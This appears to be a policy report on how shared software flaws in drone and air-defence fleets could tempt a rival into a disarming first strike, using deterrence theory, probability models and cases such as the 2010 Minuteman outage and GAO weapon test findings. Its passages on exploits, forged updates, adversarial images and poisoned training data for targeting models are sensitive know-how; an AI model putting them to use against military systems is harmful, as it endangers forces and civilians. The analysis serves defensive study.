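# Uniform Automated Forces and the Incentive for a Disarming First Strike

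## First strikes, retaliation and automated forces: the basic ideas

Since the 1950s, strategists have studied when a state can gain by attacking an opponent's forces before those forces can hit back. They worked the problem out for nuclear bombers and missiles. The same problem now arises for armed forces that depend on software, because thousands of drones or air-defence batteries running the same program share any faults in it.

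Suppose two states are in a crisis over a disputed strait. One of them, the owner, relies on several thousand drones and a network of air-defence batteries, most of which run the same software. Engineers in the other state, the rival, have found a fault in that software and believe they can trigger it remotely. If they are right, most of the drones would stay on the ground and most of the batteries would stop tracking aircraft, perhaps for a day or two. The rival's bombers could use that time to hit the airfields and command posts that the batteries protect. The chance may not last, since the owner could find and repair the fault next week. Meanwhile, the owner's generals know that such faults occur and are considering whether to launch the drones while they still work.

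A force like the owner's is uniform, or homogeneous, meaning that its units share the same software, model, component or service, and therefore its flaws. A common-mode failure occurs when a single shared cause makes many units fail at once. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw in a computer system to disrupt or control it, and a flaw can exist in a system for years without anyone having an exploit for it. The rival in the example is considering a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable an opponent's forces before they can retaliate.

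### Striking first and striking second

Much of the reasoning about such attacks goes back to Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the common view that nuclear weapons on both sides had made a general war extremely unlikely. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would probably never take off. Even if each were kept at a separate site, in a shelter that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself, its chance of surviving the attack aimed at it was about one in a million. He argued that a state deters attack with the force it could still use after the enemy had struck, which strategists now call second-strike capability.

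Wohlstetter divided the task of retaliation into six hurdles. A retaliatory force has to operate stably and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its target. Failure at any one of them prevents retaliation. Unlike the bombs Wohlstetter had in mind, an exploit could leave every drone physically intact and still stop orders from going out or aircraft from navigating. Its effects might also be temporary, so a rival that relied on one would have to follow it with physical attacks or get what it wanted before the owner's technicians restored service.

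Wohlstetter thought that spreading bombers over more bases helped only up to a point, because one bomb could still destroy a great deal of value at each base. A missile that cost $16 million could destroy a squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years. Having many separate weapons gives better protection, as the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) showed with an example in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He imagined a state that wants 100 missiles left after an attack, facing an enemy whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of its own. If the state has 200 missiles, the enemy must fire a little over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the enemy must fire more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Quadrupling the state's force therefore multiplies the number of missiles the enemy needs by about twelve.

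That result depends on the attacker having to destroy each missile separately, which is no longer necessary if the units share a flaw. Exploiting the flaw takes roughly the same effort whatever the size of the force. An exploit that stopped nine units in ten would leave 20 out of 200 or 80 out of 800, so a larger force would still have more survivors. Spreading the units across the country does not protect them from the exploit if they all run the same code.

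Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. Schelling considered a nuclear balance stable when neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first. He and Wohlstetter both illustrated the unstable case with a Western gunfight, in which either man can kill the other and the one who shoots first lives. "Strategic stability" is a looser term. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automation in nuclear systems, gives it a narrow sense, in which no country has an incentive to attempt a disarming nuclear first strike, and a broad one, in which nuclear-armed states do not fight each other at all. Neither sense quite fits the owner and the rival, who may be fighting with conventional weapons only. An owner that loses its drones may still have crewed aircraft, missiles or nuclear weapons that the exploit does not affect, so it always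 matters which forces a strike would remove.

### Preemption, prevention and mutual fear

A state attacks preemptively when it believes its opponent is about to attack, and preventively when it expects the opponent to be more dangerous later. If the rival strikes because the owner's drones are being fuelled, the attack is preemptive. If it strikes because the owner will soon repair the fault and field twice as many drones, the attack is preventive. Because an exploit stops working once the fault is repaired, the rival has a preventive motive even when the owner is not preparing to attack.

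Wohlstetter treated deterrence as a comparison of two risks, that of striking and that of holding back. Soviet leaders might judge a surprise attack the smaller risk if they faced disastrous defeat in a peripheral war or the loss of satellite states amid spreading revolt, or if they believed an American attack was coming. Only the last is a motive for preemption, and it is the most troublesome of the three because two governments can each lead the other to expect an attack.

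Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two sides' fears of attack multiply as they pass back and forth. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply left, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. Schelling used a small payoff table to show that the fears do not multiply for two calculating players who both know the basic chance that the other will attack without cause. Either that chance is high enough to make one of them shoot at once, or neither shoots, and the further layers of "he thinks that I think" change nothing.

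The spiral returned when Schelling let people act out of nervousness or on imperfect warning. A radar crew can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and with given equipment it can make one error less often only by making the other more often. A government that grows more afraid will usually respond on less evidence. That raises the chance that it attacks by mistake, which gives its opponent more reason to be afraid.

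Forces that depend on software add a new kind of ambiguous signal. If a hundred drones stop responding during a crisis, the cause may be an enemy attack or a faulty update. Failures without enemy involvement are common enough that researchers study them in their own right. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, uses the example of a Patriot missile-defence system that failed to intercept a Scud missile.

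### What machines do in armed forces in 2026

In this report, an automated force is one in which software does work that crews used to do, such as recognising targets, navigating or sorting intelligence. No state has an army that fights without people. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) finds that American military AI consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. He draws on his service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with officials, Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers.

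Drones are the clearest case. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of unmanned systems a year, most of them small aircraft that a pilot flies through an onboard camera. Some now recognise and classify targets automatically, and some can navigate without satellite signals. Some have terminal guidance, so that if the radio link fails, the drone stays on course to a target the pilot has already selected. A Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. But according to Steckler, every one of these systems still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. Swarms, in which drones coordinate among themselves, remain immature, and in January 2026 the head of the company that makes the module called talk of them "overstated".

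The best-known targeting system is Maven, which Palantir supplies to the American military. It uses computer vision to pick out objects in imagery and has recently added large language models. The software finds and sorts candidate targets, and operators work from its output. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision had raised the pace of targeting from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude had raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran.

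Less public detail is available on air defence. Because crews have only minutes or less to respond, computers have long tracked incoming aircraft and missiles and calculated where to intercept them, while crews supervise and control the firing. Cheap interceptor drones are newer. Manufacturers of systems such as Merops, whose interceptor NATO demonstrated in Poland in November 2025, advertise AI guidance. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, credit Ukraine's home-built interceptors with improving its air defences. It is hard to establish from open sources how much of an interception the crews of these newer systems leave to the machine.

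Pilots limit the damage some flaws could do. Steckler reports an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If the navigation software failed across a whole fleet, the share would presumably fall back toward the lower figure, a heavy loss that would still leave some drones working. A fault in the flight controller or the radio would ground the same drones however little autonomy they had. A force's exposure therefore depends on which component its units share and whether a person can work around its failure. Autonomy can also reduce exposure, since a drone that needs no radio link is much harder to jam.

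Forces can become uniform before they become autonomous. The Pentagon's Replicator programme set out to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. It delivered hundreds, most of them a single model, the Switchblade. Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson processors in both Russian and Ukrainian drones, so some flaws, if they exist, would affect drones on both sides of the war.

### The argument in five links

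The claim that uniform automated forces invite a first strike joins five statements together.

1. A shared flaw exists. Most of the owner's units depend on one thing that can fail, and the failure would stop them or come close to it.
2. A rival finds the flaw and can use it. It needs an exploit, and a way to get that exploit to units that may sit on closed networks or run different versions of the software.
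3. The rival believes that using the flaw would disarm the owner. Its leaders have to trust a weapon that they have probably never tried on the real force.
4. Striking looks better to the rival than waiting. A government that is sure of success may still prefer peace, fear the forces that the owner would have left, or save the exploit for a war that the other side starts.
5. The owner, fearing such a strike, moves toward early use of its own forces.

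The rival would attack on this reasoning only if the flaw, the exploit, the belief and the preference for striking were all present, and any of these can fail while the others hold. If each had a 50 per cent chance once the ones before it were in place (a figure invented to show the arithmetic), the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. The rival's belief can be wrong in either direction, since leaders may distrust an exploit that would have worked or trust one that would not. Trinkunas and Lin are pessimistic overall about new technology and stability, but they allow that it might come to favour defenders, who could feed an attacker's surveillance false data and leave him unsure that a first strike would be worthwhile. Wohlstetter would have warned against relying too heavily on that. The attacker chooses when to strike and can wait until his own doubts are small, and the defender's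 uncertainty about the attacker does not deter the attack.

The owner, by contrast, acts on suspicion, so it can move toward early use even when no exploit exists and the rival has no plan to attack. Strategists call this use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the pressure to use a force early because it may soon be disabled. One response is pre-delegation, in which leaders authorize lower commanders or machines in advance to use force if set conditions are met. Trinkunas and Lin list pre-delegation and launching on warning of an attack among the ways states might respond to new threats to their nuclear forces. Wohlstetter had already seen that alertness, dispersal and mobility make a deliberate attack less attractive but an accidental war more likely. He therefore praised the American "fail-safe" rule, under which bombers that took off on a warning turned back unless they received a definite order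 to continue. A commander with pre-delegated authority to fire when contact is lost can instead attack without a further order.

The danger grows if the dispute reaches nuclear forces. These forces depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and command posts that warn them and carry their orders. Some of the same satellites and networks also serve conventional forces. When systems are shared or closely linked in this way, which is called entanglement, an attack on one kind of force can affect the other. The nuclear-policy scholar James Acton has studied this danger at length. A rival that meant only to blind an air-defence network might cause inadvertent escalation, which is the unintended result of deliberate military acts.

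### Several literatures, no single test

This argument combines ideas from separate fields. The comparison of striking with waiting comes from nuclear deterrence theory, which Wohlstetter and Schelling wrote with bombers and missiles in mind. Shared flaws are a subject in computer security, where *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) treats the internet's common-mode failures as one of several dozen topics. In the literature on autonomy and escalation, *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) argues that autonomous systems in conventional operations could raise the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. It also suggests that AI might narrow gaps in conventional strength and so make some nuclear powers rely less on their nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider comes closest to joining computer security with deterrence, in her idea of a capability/vulnerability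 paradox and in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026). In the latter, she recalls that the film *WarGames* prompted President Reagan to order the Pentagon's first study of its own exposure to hacking.

These groups of specialists have had little contact. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that diplomats discussed autonomous weapons in one forum and cyber operations in another, with virtually no experts in common. This may partly explain why a study that tests all five links together is hard to find, if one exists.

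The nearest candidate is *Trust or Bust* (2024), a review of research on trust in autonomous weapons, which warns of "first-strike instability". But the temptation it describes comes from the attacker's own weapons, which offer the prospect of fast, accurate and cheap strikes without risk to personnel. A state could feel that temptation even if its opponent's forces had no common flaw. The rival across the strait would instead attack because it believes the owner's weapons will not work when they are needed.

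## How one flaw can disable a whole force

The drones and air-defence batteries in the strait example could share a flaw anywhere from a connector on a circuit board to a privately run satellite service. Its location matters because faults have different effects. Some disable a unit, so a drone stays on the ground or a battery stops tracking. Others give it false information, so it keeps working but flies to the wrong place or fails to react to an approaching bomber. A few let an outsider take control of the unit. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, similarly distinguishes between hacking a system, "spoofing" it with false data, and tricking it by exploiting its predictable reactions.

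Disabling the owner's units is enough for a disarming first strike. Deceiving them can work too, provided the crews do not notice and switch to manual control before the bombers arrive. Taking control of them would give the rival the biggest advantage, since it could then use the owner's drones to attack the owner's airfields, but the rival would have to understand the drones well enough to command them. Scharre's worst case is "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces. He thinks hacking, an ordinary malfunction or an unexpected interaction with the surroundings could cause it.

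### What the units might have in common

Shared hardware faults take the longest to repair, because technicians have to open each unit and replace the defective part. Most such faults disable the unit, although a chip that someone tampered with at the factory could in principle give that person control. Parts age at different rates, so wear and corrosion seldom stop every unit on the same day. Such failures are of little use for a surprise attack unless the attacker can trigger them at will.

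Operating software, which runs a unit's computers, radios and controls, can fail in every unit at the same time. Scharre writes that when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on the type's first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the date line, even though its existence was well known. All eight aircraft were affected because they ran the same code and met the same trigger on the same flight.

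Systems running identical code do not always fail together. In 1991, for example, a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* traces the failure to a timing error that made the computer less precise the longer it ran without a restart. A battery restarted that morning should therefore have tracked better than one that had been running for days. Technical specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on for so long.

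Some errors of this kind will remain in any large program. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower range would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Only some of these could stop an aircraft, and an enemy could use even fewer.

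Units that recognise targets with an AI model may also share its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to an input. A drone with a fault in its weights usually flies normally, but its software mistakes a lorry for a tank or misses a tank altogether.

Manufacturers use an update channel to repair software and replace weights in units already in service. A bad update can disable every unit that installs it. A forged update can do any of the three things, because whoever can replace a drone's software can decide what the drone does. But a force that goes without quick updates keeps its flaws for longer, as the Patriot crews did.

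Drones from different makers can depend on the same external navigation signals and communications services. Satellite navigation signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a nearby transmitter can drown them out. A jammed drone cannot determine its position unless it has another way to navigate. A false signal gives the drone the wrong position, which lets the attacker steer it to some extent.

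Losing a communications service cuts off orders and video but leaves the drones intact. In RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), the naval analyst Sidharth Kaushal explains that sea drone operators use Starlink antennas to guide the craft and to watch video that helps them classify targets. A force can lose a commercial service through a fault or an attack or, as the headline suggests, because the owner shuts it down.

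### Copies of software and groups of people

Scharre argues that a flaw in one system is likely to be present in every identical system, so an enemy who can hack one weapon can probably hack the others. He therefore asks militaries to consider what he calls aggregate damage potential, the harm that all the operating weapons of one type could do if they began to fail together. People seem much safer to him in this respect, because different people in the same situation may reach very different conclusions, and it is "extremely unlikely" that thousands of them would make the same mistake in the same way.

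The contrast is real, but soldiers vary less than it suggests, because armies work hard to make them act alike through common orders, drills, manuals and equipment. One wrong order can send a whole division down the wrong road, and a mistake in a training course can reach everyone who takes it. At Dhahran, the specialists who held back the patch had all wrongly discounted the same possibility before the computer failed.

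Soldiers given the same bad order will carry it out at different times and with different degrees of care, and some will notice that something is wrong and stop. Copies of a program in the same state give the same output for the same input, and they keep doing so until someone intervenes. Their errors can therefore be almost completely linked, while soldiers' errors are only partly linked. Uniformity also speeds up repairs, since one good patch can correct a thousand drones overnight, while retraining a thousand soldiers takes much longer.

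Scharre compares weapons that select their own targets with weapons that wait for a person's approval, and his main concern is that the first kind will fire at the wrong things. A disarming strike requires a different failure, in which the weapons stop responding. Human control is a weaker safeguard against that failure. A person who must approve each shot can stop a malfunctioning weapon after its first mistake, but cannot launch a drone whose flight computer has shut down. All eight F-22s had pilots, and their computers still failed.

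### The chance of losing nearly everything

A simple calculation shows what a shared flaw changes. Suppose the owner has 1,000 drones, the rival must disable at least 950 of them before it dares to attack, and each drone has a 0.8 probability of failing under the rival's attack.

If the drones fail independently, the average loss is 1,000 × 0.8, or 800. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 13 drones, so the actual loss will nearly always be close to 800. A loss of 950 would be almost 12 standard deviations above the average, with a probability below one in 10⁴⁰. The rival can count on causing heavy damage but has practically no chance of reaching its target.

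Now suppose that all the drones share one flaw, and that the rival's exploit has a 0.8 probability of working on all of them and otherwise works on none. The average loss is still 800 drones, because 0.8 × 1,000 = 800. But the rival now has an 80% chance of disabling the whole force.

Dividing the force into types that fail independently gives results in between. With four types of 250 drones each, the rival must succeed against all four, because succeeding against three would disable only 750 drones. Its chance of success is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. With ten types of 100, the rival again needs every one, because nine would disable only 900 drones, and its chance falls to 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11.

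| How the 1,000 drones fail | Average loss | Chance of losing at least 950 | Chance of losing at least 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 800 | practically zero | practically certain |
| All through one shared flaw | 800 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| In four independent types | 800 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| In ten independent types | 800 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

Uniformity therefore changes the spread of outcomes but not the average. Whether that helps the rival depends on how much of the force it has to disable. If disabling 500 drones were enough, the uniform force would be the owner's best choice in the table, because only it has a substantial chance of avoiding a loss that large. The third column applies to a disarming first strike, because the attacker has to fear whatever survives.

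This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the rival has the same odds against every type, although in practice it may know one drone far better than another. The second is that the types have nothing in common, which is rarer than one would expect from a list of different manufacturers. If all ten types need the same communications service to operate, and the rival has a 0.3 probability of bringing it down, the chance of losing at least 950 drones rises from 0.11 to about 0.38. This is because the rival can now succeed either by breaking the service or, failing that, by defeating all ten types.

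### Separating shared failures from independent ones

Reliability engineers have long faced the same problem in machines that carry spare parts in case one fails. They call these common-cause failures, treated here as the same as common-mode failures. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains that the model splits a component's failure rate into a share β, from causes that affect the whole group, and a remainder, 1 − β, from random failures of that component alone. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* adds the assumption that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs.

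Suppose a drone has two flight computers, either of which can fly it, and each fails on 1 per cent of flights. If the failures are independent, both computers fail on one flight in 10,000. If β is 5 per cent, a shared cause stops both on 5 flights in 10,000 and coinciding random failures stop both on about one more, so the drone is roughly six times as likely to crash. A third computer would reduce the risk to one in a million if all failures were independent. With the shared cause, it reduces the risk only from about 6 in 10,000 to 5, because adding identical computers doesn't protect against a fault they all have.

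The same model applies to a fleet. If each of the 1,000 drones has a 1 per cent chance of being out of service on a given day, and β is again 5 per cent, nine or ten drones will be out of service on an ordinary day. The whole fleet will be out of service on about one day in 2,000, or once in five and a half years. The average is still ten drones a day, so an officer who looked only at the maintenance averages would notice nothing unusual before the whole fleet failed.

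The assumption that everything fails at once is a simplification. The alpha-factor model is more detailed: engineers use failure records to estimate how often a fault affects two components, three components and so on up to the whole group. Those records come mostly from accidents. ReliaSoft's examples of common causes include vibration, temperature, contaminants and poor maintenance, none of which depends on whether there is a war. An enemy with an exploit would choose when to use it, so a failure estimated from accident records to occur on one day in 2,000 could come on the first morning of a war. A low β in peacetime is therefore weak evidence of safety in a crisis.

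### Shared failures in real forces

In the 1960s a safety device disabled part of the force that the United States most relied on to survive a first strike. The device was in the W47, the warhead of the submarine-launched Polaris missile. The warhead's designers at the Livermore laboratory wanted to ensure that an accidental detonation at one point in its conventional explosive would not cause a nuclear explosion. A moratorium on nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 kept them from developing an inherently safe design, so they fitted a mechanical device instead. Corrosion later jammed it. In many of the warheads that inspectors sampled, the device could not finish arming the weapon, so a large fraction of the W47s would not have worked, and that fraction was growing as the warheads aged. The laboratory replaced the primary, the part of the warhead that sets off the rest.

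Concealing the submarines protected the missiles from attack, but it could not stop the same part from corroding in one warhead after another. The failure spread gradually, so it fits poorly with the beta-factor model, in which a whole group fails at once. To exploit the fault, an enemy would have had to learn of it and judge how many warheads still worked.

A related problem affected at least seven designs from two laboratories. When American scientists resumed testing, they found that the radioactive ageing of warhead components reduced the explosive power of some weapons more than they had expected. Aged versions of the W45 missile warhead and the B43 bomb gave only half the predicted power. Anyone who had counted the affected designs as independent types, as in the table, would have overestimated how much protection they gave. By the late 1980s the laboratories considered this problem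 much less likely to recur, but they warned that modern warheads shared explosives, detonators and security features. The laboratories were arguing for continued nuclear testing at the time, which gave them a reason to stress the danger, but the test results do not depend on that argument.

On 23 October 2010 a misaligned circuit card cut off communication between 50 Minuteman III missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming and the five underground launch centres that control them. *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* (Burns, 2013) reports the investigators' finding that the card, a replacement, sat an eighth of an inch short of its proper position. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the electronic queries that the centres send to the missiles fell out of sync, like 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie frequency.

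The squadron's 50 missiles were a third of the 150 at the base and a ninth of the national fleet of 450. The failure lasted nearly 45 minutes according to Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, and nearly an hour according to Burns. The same fault had occurred in 1998, but the Air Force had never adopted some of the recommendations investigators made then. One was to lay a straightedge across the cards after replacing any of them, to check that they were level. The 2010 report concluded that this might have prevented the failure completely. The units shared a maintenance habit as well as a piece of hardware, which is another reason to doubt that people always supply the variety that machines lack.

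Officials said they found no sign of malice and that back-up systems were working. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*, the Air Force never lost the ability to launch the missiles. Cronk mentions an airborne launch control centre that could have taken over on the president's orders. But John Noonan, who had served on missile crews at the base, told a Washington audience that he saw "a very serious reliability issue", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Both views can be right, because the fault left the missiles with a second route for orders and so did not disarm them, but a rival able to block both routes would have disabled a ninth of the land-based force.

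One badly seated card caused all 50 missiles to lose communication. Noonan's experience shows how unlikely this would have been if the missiles had failed independently. In about 300 alerts of 24 hours each, he had seen a single missile lose communication perhaps three or four times. Even if every missile had a 1 per cent chance of dropping out on any given day, a higher rate than his memory implies, the probability of losing all 50 on the same day through independent failures would be 0.01⁵⁰, or one in 10¹⁰⁰.

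The outage most relevant to drones was in Starlink, a commercial service. At 10:41 p.m. on 24 July 2025, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that it was down "across the entire front". Service had returned by about 1:05 a.m., according to *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025). Ukrainian forces use thousands of Starlink terminals, partly because the system has resisted jamming well. That resistance did not prevent this outage, which Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice president, blamed on the failure of "key internal software services that operate the core network", as quoted in *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025).

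Units on the ground had intact drones and working terminals but no connection. Brovdi wrote that crews flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company runs a system that combines video from thousands of drone crews, told Hunder that without an internet connection the ability to conduct combat operations is "practically gone". Dmitriev was speaking about such a loss in general, while Brovdi's account of that night suggests the force was badly hampered but still fighting.

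The outage was also of little use to Russia. Nobody could have planned an offensive around an internal software failure at a private company, and Ukrainian officials say that Russian troops in Ukraine widely use Starlink themselves. A rival that caused such an outage and did not depend on the service would know the hour in advance and could have its aircraft ready. But an outage as short as July 2025's two and a half hours would leave it little time to destroy an army along a front of that length, and the crews would spend that time improvising.

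### When the shared part is an AI model

AI models introduce a kind of fault that is hard to look for. Engineers can read the rules that an ordinary program follows, but a neural network, the kind of model behind image recognition, learns from examples, and its designers often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, who produced images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. Networks that usually recognised objects about as well as people did identified these images as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The experiment is more than a decade old, so its results are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but it shows that a model can perform well on average and still make a mistake that no person would make.

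Drones that carry the same weights will all make the same mistake when given the same image, but in the field they receive different images. One sees a painted roof from the north at noon, and another sees it from the west at dusk through a different camera. An enemy would need a pattern that worked from many angles and in many kinds of light, and it would probably still fail to fool some drones. Their failures are therefore less closely linked than those of the F-22s, which all crossed the International Date Line.

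Models with different weights can share weaknesses too. Developers often train on the same public data or start from the same published model, and an image built to fool one network often fools others, an effect researchers call transfer. Corrupted examples in a popular data set could also reach several manufacturers at once, although whether they did any harm would depend on how each manufacturer filtered its data and trained its model. Drones with four different models may therefore count as fewer than four independent types in the earlier table.

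It is much harder to say how many fewer. Researchers can measure transfer on public image classifiers and chatbots because anyone may send them thousands of inputs. An armed force may train its targeting model on classified pictures and run it on a closed network, so an enemy cannot study the data or test an attack. A high rate of transfer between two public models therefore cannot be used to estimate the chance that one pattern would blind two makers' drones. But secrecy does not guarantee that this chance is low, because a contractor may have built the classified model on top of a public one.

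Even a successful deception would often leave the force able to fight. Most drone pilots can still see the target through the camera and overrule the software. If the Maven targeting system lost Claude, its pace would fall from 5,000 targets a day to about 1,000, going by the figures Steckler cites. That would slow a campaign but would not ground any aircraft. A shared fault in the weights is most dangerous when no one can check the result in time, as in an interceptor's last seconds of flight or when a drone continues toward its target after losing its radio link.

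## How often serious flaws are found in weapon systems

Engineers learned of the F-22's date-line fault only when the aircraft's computers shut down over the Pacific. Armed forces can also look for faults in advance by having their own specialists attack a weapon. The results of such tests are the best public evidence on whether a serious flaw exists, which is the first step in the argument. Nearly all of these results come from the United States, so anyone assessing Russian or Chinese weapons has to guess from the American record.

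### What American testers found between 2012 and 2017

In October 2018, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, its first study of cybersecurity in new weapons. GAO's auditors read reports of tests that Pentagon teams had run on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed the testers, the National Security Agency (NSA) and officials from nine major programmes. They concluded that nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had "mission-critical" vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could keep a weapon from doing its job. Operational tests come late in development, but engineers can still make repairs before troops receive the weapon. The findings are a baseline from a decade ago and may no longer describe the same weapons.

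In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several programmes had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default password, so the testers looked it up on the internet. One team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens and interfere with the system. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

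The test teams used mostly basic methods. The Pentagon sorts attackers into four levels of skill, from "nascent" to "advanced", and the teams generally imitated the lower three. In some cases they shut down parts of a system just by scanning it, a routine first step to learn what the system contains. They had to stop one test after a scan because of safety concerns. For a rival that only wants to ground the owner's drones, these shutdowns matter more than the stolen passwords.

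Some systems did better. One satisfactorily kept out remote attackers, but not insiders, who have accounts, or "near-siders", who have no account but can get physically close, such as visitors touring a ship. A flaw that only insiders and near-siders can exploit would be of limited use to a rival that has to stop thousands of drones on the same night.

Operators often failed to notice the attacks. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected, and another escaped notice even though it was deliberately "noisy". In one case the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. When a team rebooted a system to simulate a disabling attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

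These operators mistook an attack for an ordinary crash, much as Schelling's radar crew could mistake a bomber for a seagull. An owner whose equipment crashes every week gets little warning from one more crash. Being used to crashes might also keep the owner from launching its drones in a panic over a faulty update. In another test, the operators needed outside help to restore the system. GAO does not say how long that took, which is what a rival planning to send bombers during the outage would most want to know.

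Some of the flaws were already known. One team found that a programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system again. Officials said they had worked out a solution and blamed contractor error for the failure to apply it. Another team exploited 10 flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

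Negligence only partly explains why known flaws remain unrepaired. Officials from one programme were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but said that fully testing a patch could take months because the system was so complex. A bad patch could cause a catastrophe in an aircraft or a missile, rather than the inconvenience it would cause in an email system. Some weapons also have to return to particular places to receive new software. In the example of the strait, the rival feared that the owner might repair the fault within a week. GAO's evidence suggests that repair can come much longer after discovery, which would give the rival more time to prepare and less reason to hurry.

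Officials and experts told GAO that weapons programmes had paid little attention to cybersecurity until around 2014. Under the Pentagon's main policy on requirements, programmes did not have to treat resistance to cyberattack as one of a weapon's essential capabilities. Some programme offices then tried to avoid cybersecurity tests, arguing that they should not be judged on a requirement they did not have. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had a generation of weapons whose designers had not adequately considered cybersecurity. Adding protection to a finished weapon is harder and more expensive than designing it in, so those weapons are likely to keep some of their weaknesses for a long time.

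### Why programme officials disputed the results

Many of the officials GAO interviewed believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. When asked for evidence, officials at one agency listed the security controls they had installed but could not point to any test results. Installed controls can still fail. One system, for example, limited what each user could do but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them.

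Officials whose programmes had been tested objected, more persuasively, that the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have, and that some had asked for details of the design. They argued that a test is unrealistic if the programme office has to show the testers where the problems are. Test organisations and the NSA answered that real attackers do not face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra help lets a short test imitate a capable opponent.

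The tests were considerably limited in time and scope. Most assessments lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Testers could not attack one contractor's corporate network even though the weapon used it. In other tests, they had to avoid classified networks or use simulated external connections. They generally did not examine industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines, and they did not look for counterfeit parts.

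Giving testers a head start is a fair substitute for months of spying only if the spying would have succeeded, and GAO could not establish that for each weapon. The one-hour break-in therefore shows how quickly a team with help got in, but it is weak evidence of how long an enemy would take. One test official made a similar point about the nine-second password, saying that an attacker with months available would not care whether a password took hours or days to break. The success rate is stronger evidence than the speed, because small teams with simple tools found serious flaws in nearly every programme, and more time or skill could only have revealed more of them.

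### What has changed since 2018

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is an independent office that judges whether new weapons work as intended. For fiscal 2018, DOT&E reported that its red teams, which play the attacker, were more often having trouble breaking into networks or staying in them. It called this encouraging but estimated that potential enemies were improving at least as fast. A year later, DOT&E warned in its *Cyber Assessments* of a widening gap between the abilities of its red teams and those of hostile states. That summary drew on nearly 40 assessments with military commands and services and more than 60 tests of individual programmes. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E said that shortages of people and resources still limited its ability to imitate a state attacker.

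In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that "relatively simple" cyberattacks delivered by radio had caused critical disruptions to missions. The finding is relevant to drones because most of them depend on radio links. In 2018, several programme officials told GAO that weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct internet connection. GAO replied that attackers could also get in through radio and radar receivers.

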